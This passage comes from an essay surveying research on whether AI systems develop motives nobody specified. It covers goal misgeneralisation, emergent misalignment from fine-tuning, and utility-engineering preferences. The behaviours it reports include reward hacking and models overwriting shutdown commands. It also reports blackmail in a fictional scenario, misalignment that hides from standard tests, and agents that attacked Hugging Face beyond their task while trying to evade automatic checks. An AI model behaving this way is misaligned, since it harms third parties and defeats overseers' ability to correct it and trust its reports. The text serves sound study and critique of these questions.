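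In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, so it seemed to favour colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revised that conclusion, using more than 1,000 agents trained in a simpler maze. An image on a screen has separate red, green and blue channels, and the agents had learned to detect the target through an arbitrary one of them. The preference could also change when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run, and kept everything else the same.

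In such a case the designers used the same levels, rewards and procedure each time but got machines with different preferences. On the causal reading of the objection, the seed put the preference in. But nobody picks a seed to give a machine a goal, and nobody could tell from the seed what goal it would produce.

The reply also assumes that designers know what to vary. Moving the coin was easy once somebody had thought of it. Shah and colleagues imagined an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. If she had always met her friends in restaurants, it might learn to book restaurants and keep booking them when she wanted a video call. Training data always have many features that happen never to change, and people may not notice these features until they change.

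Later methods try to make training less dependent on such foresight. Ordinary training aims at a high average score. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it there loses only

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000} = 0.01$$

points per level on average, which training may never correct. An agent's *regret* on a level is the gap between the best possible score and its own, and on the unusual level that gap is the full 10 points. Training that aims to make the largest regret as small as possible therefore can't neglect that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to the best average, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid mazes, existing regret-based methods did better than standard training, though they did not always find the policy the theory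 calls for. The unusual level must also be one that the designer's software can generate.

Another possibility is for the system to offer a person a choice of goals. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tested a proprietary method that used unlabelled pictures from the new levels to generate two rules that could explain the old rewards. A person then chose between them, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. That is a clear improvement, but the person had only two rules to choose from and could easily recognise the right one.

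### Do these agents have goals?

Fortnow could accept all these results and still say that the agents want nothing. Shah and colleagues would not object, because their definition requires only that people can describe the behaviour as performing some task well. It does not require a desire or an internal representation of a goal.

The CoinRun agent is a weak example of a machine with a goal of its own. The trivial program that always moves right collected nearly as many coins, and few people would say that program has a goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent may not register the coin. They trained a helper to decide when the agent should consult an expert. A helper that saw the screen requested advice only when the coin was present, while one that saw only the agent's internal representation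 requested it more often when the coin was absent and seemed to be responding to ledges. So the agent probably did not reject the coin in favour of something else.

It is also hard to say what the agent's goal would be. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward rated positions just before the wall highest. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

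Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to settle such questions. Let τ be the path an agent takes. They asked how probable that path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward *R*, averaged over many possible rewards weighted by how plausible each is:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

They compared this with the path's probability under an average of simple "devices", which respond to each observation by a fixed rule and have no goal. If the first number is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only 0.07 for a mostly random path. But the researchers had constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation becomes impractical for anything as complicated as CoinRun. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that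 no objective measure is possible, because the answer depends on what one assumes about goals and agents.

The behavioural sense of "goal" is enough for the safety claim, but Omohundro's argument also requires a machine that plans, and none of these experiments tested for planning. Langosco and colleagues said that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

Better evidence of planning came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no planner built in. They found that parts of the network store the direction each box will move from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, the network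 erases the last few steps so that another route can replace them.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by altering the network. Erasing what 59 of these parts had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other parts cut it by 10.5 per cent. By changing the stored directions, they could make the agent take a different move that they had chosen about 88 per cent of the time. Training had produced this planning method without anyone writing a planner into the network, and the method comes close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues had described.

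The Sokoban network planned how to get boxes onto targets, as its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent did something its designers did not want, but nobody has shown that it did so by planning. Neither game contains an off switch, so neither agent could have learned to protect one.

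## Unsupplied motives in language models and agents, 2024 to 2026

Language models write software, give advice and operate computers, so an unwanted motive in one of them would matter more than in the CoinRun agent, which could do little except run past its coin. It is also much harder to list what went into a language model. A company first trains it to predict an enormous amount of text, most of which strangers wrote, and then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant. Nearly all the evidence about motives in these systems comes from what they write or do, so "motive" has its behavioural sense here.

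### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called *emergent misalignment*, which they had discovered by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They took models that already worked as assistants and *fine-tuned* them, training them a little further on a narrow set of examples. In each example a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

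*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a summary in Japanese, gives the main figures for OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80 per cent of the time afterwards. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. In one philosophical answer, it said that humanity should be enslaved to AI. The 20 per cent figure applies only to those questions and is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

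*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the study's control models did not become hostile, whether they were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested in order to learn from it. Those educational examples still contained insecure code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the hostility.

A simple calculation suggests why the stated purpose might matter. Suppose that a model can imitate many kinds of author, and that training shifts it towards whichever kind would have written the examples. Let *M* be a malicious author and *H* a helpful one. If $O_0$ is the odds of *M* against *H* at the start, the odds after *n* examples are

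$$O_n = O_0\left(\frac{P(\text{flaw}\mid M)}{P(\text{flaw}\mid H)}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw 80 per cent of the time while a helpful one does so by mistake 2 per cent of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds by 40, so after three examples they are 64 to 1 in favour of malice. A malicious programmer will also give malicious answers about medicine. But if a student asks for flawed code, both kinds of programmer will supply it, so the odds do not change. This is only a rough picture, because training adjusts parameters and does not calculate odds, and it left most of GPT-4o's answers harmless.

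Emergent misalignment is hard to explain on Samuel's account. The researchers supplied the aim of writing insecure code. Praising Nazis does not help with that aim, so it does not easily count as a subsidiary intention. But a hostile answer to a question is much weaker evidence of a goal than a hostile plan carried out over many steps.

### Hidden by ordinary tests

In later work by some of the same researchers, a stated educational purpose confined the misalignment to certain contexts without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 did become significantly misaligned after training on the educational examples, but showed it only when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

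They produced the same pattern with recipes. In one training set, 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this set gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved normally when a user wrote that they were bored on a road trip, but when the user wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

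Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. Likewise, a misaligned model trained on up to 10,000 further examples of good behaviour could pass the standard test but still fail when the question contained coding cues.

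These results weaken Pinker's and LeCun's claim that people will correct machines as they go along, because people can correct only the faults they find. Ofria's self-copying programs had evolved to pass his tests, but nobody selected the fish model for hiding anything, and it had only learned to associate poison with fish.

The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did make models misaligned, but that small changes in the training data greatly altered the outcome. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but much of this improvement came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. A trait that changes this easily falls short of the lasting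 final goal that Omohundro's argument requires. It also makes a model's behaviour hard to predict from a description of its training data.

### Permission to cheat

Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that bad behavior spread in a similar way from cheating that a model had learned through reinforcement learning. The model had learned reward hacking, or earning points without doing the work properly, on coding tasks. The setting resembled the training companies use for their products, where an automatic check such as a software test awards the points.

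Misalignment spread beyond the coding tasks. Further training with human feedback, the usual way to make an assistant polite and harmless, left some of it in place. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model was then misaligned only in some contexts.

The remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to add a sentence to the training prompts saying that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still cheat and be rewarded for it, but the cheating is less likely to spread into other kinds of bad behaviour. In the calculation above, permission brings the ratio closer to 1, because an honest assistant would also take a shortcut that its employer had approved. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models.

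This sentence changes neither the points nor the actions that earn them, so it should make little difference if a machine simply acquired whatever the reward favoured. But something like the action's meaning seems to affect what the model learns from it. Turner had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained by reward need not come to seek reward. Here, the same rewarded act leads to different dispositions depending on the words around it.

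However, the words do not work like an instruction in a program. Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on three sets of bad examples: insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. Each time, it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions. But the inoculating sentence then triggered misalignment, and so did innocent sentences of a similar form, including ones with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on answers it had generated itself or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so it may have less of this problem than the simplest experiments suggest.

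### Preferences nobody specified

Emergent misalignment appears after someone trains a model on bad behaviour, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 models without training them further. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of them, with the options in both orders.

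People can report random whims when someone forces them to choose, and so can a model. The test was whether the choices fitted together. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* depends on the gap between their averages, $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$, and on their combined variance, $s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$:

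$$\text{chance of picking } x = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the best over the middle one 84 per cent of the time and the best over the worst 98 per cent of the time. Researchers can fit the averages and variances to some of the choices and see whether they predict the others.

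Another check is to look for cycles, where a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found some values that companies had tried to prevent, including cases where a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

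Nobody wrote these rankings down, so they count against the motive claim if "supplied" means specified. It is less certain that they are motives. *Utility Engineering* calls them value systems that guide a model's actions, but the choices behind them are answers to a questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. All 28 rankings predicted new choices well, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. But when the researchers used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, they found a gap between what the models ranked highly and what moved them to act.

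Other critics doubt that a single ranking describes the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the rule that if a model usually chooses *A* over *B* and *B* over *C*, it should choose *A* over *C* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b broke this rule in moral dilemmas more than random noise would explain, which suggests that it may switch between several rankings. The criticism applies less directly to *Utility Engineering* than it seems to. A model with a single ranking follows the rule when every outcome is equally noisy, but the formula above gives each outcome its own variance. If *C* in the earlier example has a variance of 15.5, a model with one ranking will choose *A* over *B* 84 per cent of the time and *A* over *C* only 69 per cent of the time.

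Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices given for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers were so far from meeting this condition that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. But the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so they may just have estimated badly. The result is more relevant to whether people can rely on an AI to shop for them than to whether the AI has preferences of its own.

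### Models that resist being switched off

In 1999 Harris thought nobody needed to fear a program they could unplug. By 2025 researchers were testing whether language models would let people shut them down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a test in which models working through a series of maths problems were asked partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

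Clearer instructions change the result, which is evidence about why the models resisted shutdown. Explaining which instruction takes priority should make little difference if a model values staying on for its own sake, but a large difference if conflicting orders to finish the problems and to shut down caused the resistance. It should also make a difference to a machine like Russell's coffee robot, which would gain nothing by disabling the human if its owner changed its goal to fetching the coffee unless somebody switches it off. The finding therefore counts against a survival instinct, but it does not show whether the resistance came from confusion over instructions or from the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro described.

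The blackmail that John Clark mentioned to the Extropians in 2025 came from a fictional scenario. Researchers cast a model as a company's assistant, and it found emails revealing that an employee who could obstruct its goal was having an affair. The model sometimes used the affair to blackmail him. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The experiment shows that a model can work out this plan and carry it out in a story, but it provides little evidence of how often one would do so in an office where it had other options, such as sending an email.

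### The motive behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking skill. LeCun said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

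Each agent was instructed to break into a target program through one named flaw and told that other approaches would fail. The task was unintentionally impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the test's programs. Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. In the sample that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that it was supposed to carry out the attack. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

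Most of the agents seem to have wanted a passing score. METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By the model's count, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score them, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. There was little sign of hostility to people. When agents wrote about avoiding detection, they nearly always meant detection by automatic checks. They were also mistaken about the scorer, because OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to get past.

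Samuel could call most of this subsidiary intention. People gave the agents a score to earn, and the agents derived their other intentions from that. Roughly the same thing happened to the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, except that these agents had also received an instruction that ruled out the method they chose.

The agents' apparent concern for one another is harder to trace to the score. In 21 of the 100 cases the classifier found a wish to help peers or the group. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help their own task, and some took risks that ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. An animal with a survival instinct would be reluctant to take such risks, so the behaviour fits Drexler's view that AI need not acquire that instinct. It gives less support to his hope that AI without one will be easier to steer. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had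 trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain the behaviour. But the agents had no instruction to collaborate here, and METR did not investigate how the motive arose in training.

The figures call for some caution because METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model used for about 5 per cent of the attackers. Written reasoning can also be misleading. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues cite, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer, and the models often used it but mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

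### Chimpanzees and actors

*Lessons from a Chimp* is the most thorough criticism of this kind of research. It compares studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and they thought the danger was serious enough to deserve better experiments.

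A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but they had not counted how often she produced meaningless pairs of signs, so nobody could tell whether she had produced this one by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to converse. When he reviewed the videotapes systematically, he found that Nim's longest sentence was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

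Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the work on AI. In the often-repeated story of GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a visual puzzle for it, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included making an unexpected move, which might just be a bad one. In some studies of models that deliberately underperform, researchers instructed the models to underperform and then reported that they did.

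The criticism also covers the wording of the stories. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better, nobody is alarmed when it wavers between them. But when the conflicting orders are to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, people take the same wavering as evidence that AI resists its makers. An experimenter who wants to rule out conflicting instructions as the explanation should run both versions.

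Finally, they doubt that a model has any settled character that could have a motive. They compare it to an actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat convincingly and improvise new scenes. An actor who betrays his friends on stage has not shown that he would betray them in real life. A model has learned from a great deal of human writing about schemers, so a researcher who gives it a plot with a secret, a threat and a deadline has all but asked it to continue the story.

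This is a strong argument against drawing conclusions from the blackmail story, and a fairly strong one against the more dramatic accounts of shutdown. It is weaker against the emergent misalignment study, which Summerfield and colleagues single out for its careful tests of how the behaviour generalised. The study compared models that differed only in their training examples, and its questions did not encourage the models to behave badly.

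Role-play may still be the right explanation of emergent misalignment. It would account for the fishing trip and for the effect of permission to cheat, since actors change their behaviour with the scene. But it is reassuring only if the performance has no real effects. A model that plays a burglar while it has access to somebody's computers has carried out a burglary, and the systems at Hugging Face were real. For the safety claim to hold, people would have to control which role the model plays, and few would have thought to check for a cue like the fish recipes.

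Summerfield and colleagues also argue that models capable of harm are less worrying if they merely follow instructions, because "you can tell them what to do". That is true of compliant models, but a year later large numbers of agents at OpenAI took a different route from the one they were told to take.

### "It was in the data"

A defender of the objection can accept all these results and reply that people put the motives in through the training data, even if no one meant to. Human writing is full of ambition, revenge and fear of death, and a machine that learns to predict that writing will learn about these too.

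There is good evidence for part of this reply. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four models using sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal.

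Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning on bad examples draws on a malicious character already present in the model rather than building one from nothing. If so, the model learned its hostility the way it learned French, from the text it was trained on. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also questions whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising, given how similar the examples already look inside the original model.

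But data do not settle the outcome alone. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on identical insecure code. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. The cheaper method, LoRA, leaves a table of parameters *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, LoRA adjusts only 65,536. LoRA brought out the malicious persona, while full fine-tuning on the same examples moved the models in the opposite direction.

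*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* proposes that training takes the easiest way to reduce the model's errors. When only a few weights can change, it is easier to bring forward a character who would write bad code than to learn the bad code separately. When more can change, the model can learn the code as an isolated skill. An engineer who chose LoRA to save money would thus have changed the machine's apparent motives without adding or removing any examples. In the maze experiments on colour and shape, changing the random seed had a similar effect.

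Anyone who replies that the motive was in the data also gives up the premise that a goal enters a machine only when somebody deliberately puts it there. Novelists who wrote about tyrants did not mean to give a computer a goal, and the companies that collected their books did not want one. The reply therefore relies on the causal reading of "put in", which hardly anyone disputed.

It also undermines two of the reasons people gave for expecting machines to be harmless. A model can learn malice from text that well-meaning people collected, without Pinker's malevolent designer. It can also pick up the drives that Zador and LeCun attributed to natural selection because, as Drexler warned, it learns from the writing of people who have them.

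The reply has a practical benefit, because if motives come from data and training methods, engineers can look for them there and change them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* argues that people can predict when a model will take on the malicious persona and prevent it, either by inoculation or by keeping fine-tuning from moving the model in that direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports some success with blocking the direction completely, and the persona did not return during a second pass through the training examples. Other researchers tried the milder measure of penalising the features associated with misalignment, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass.
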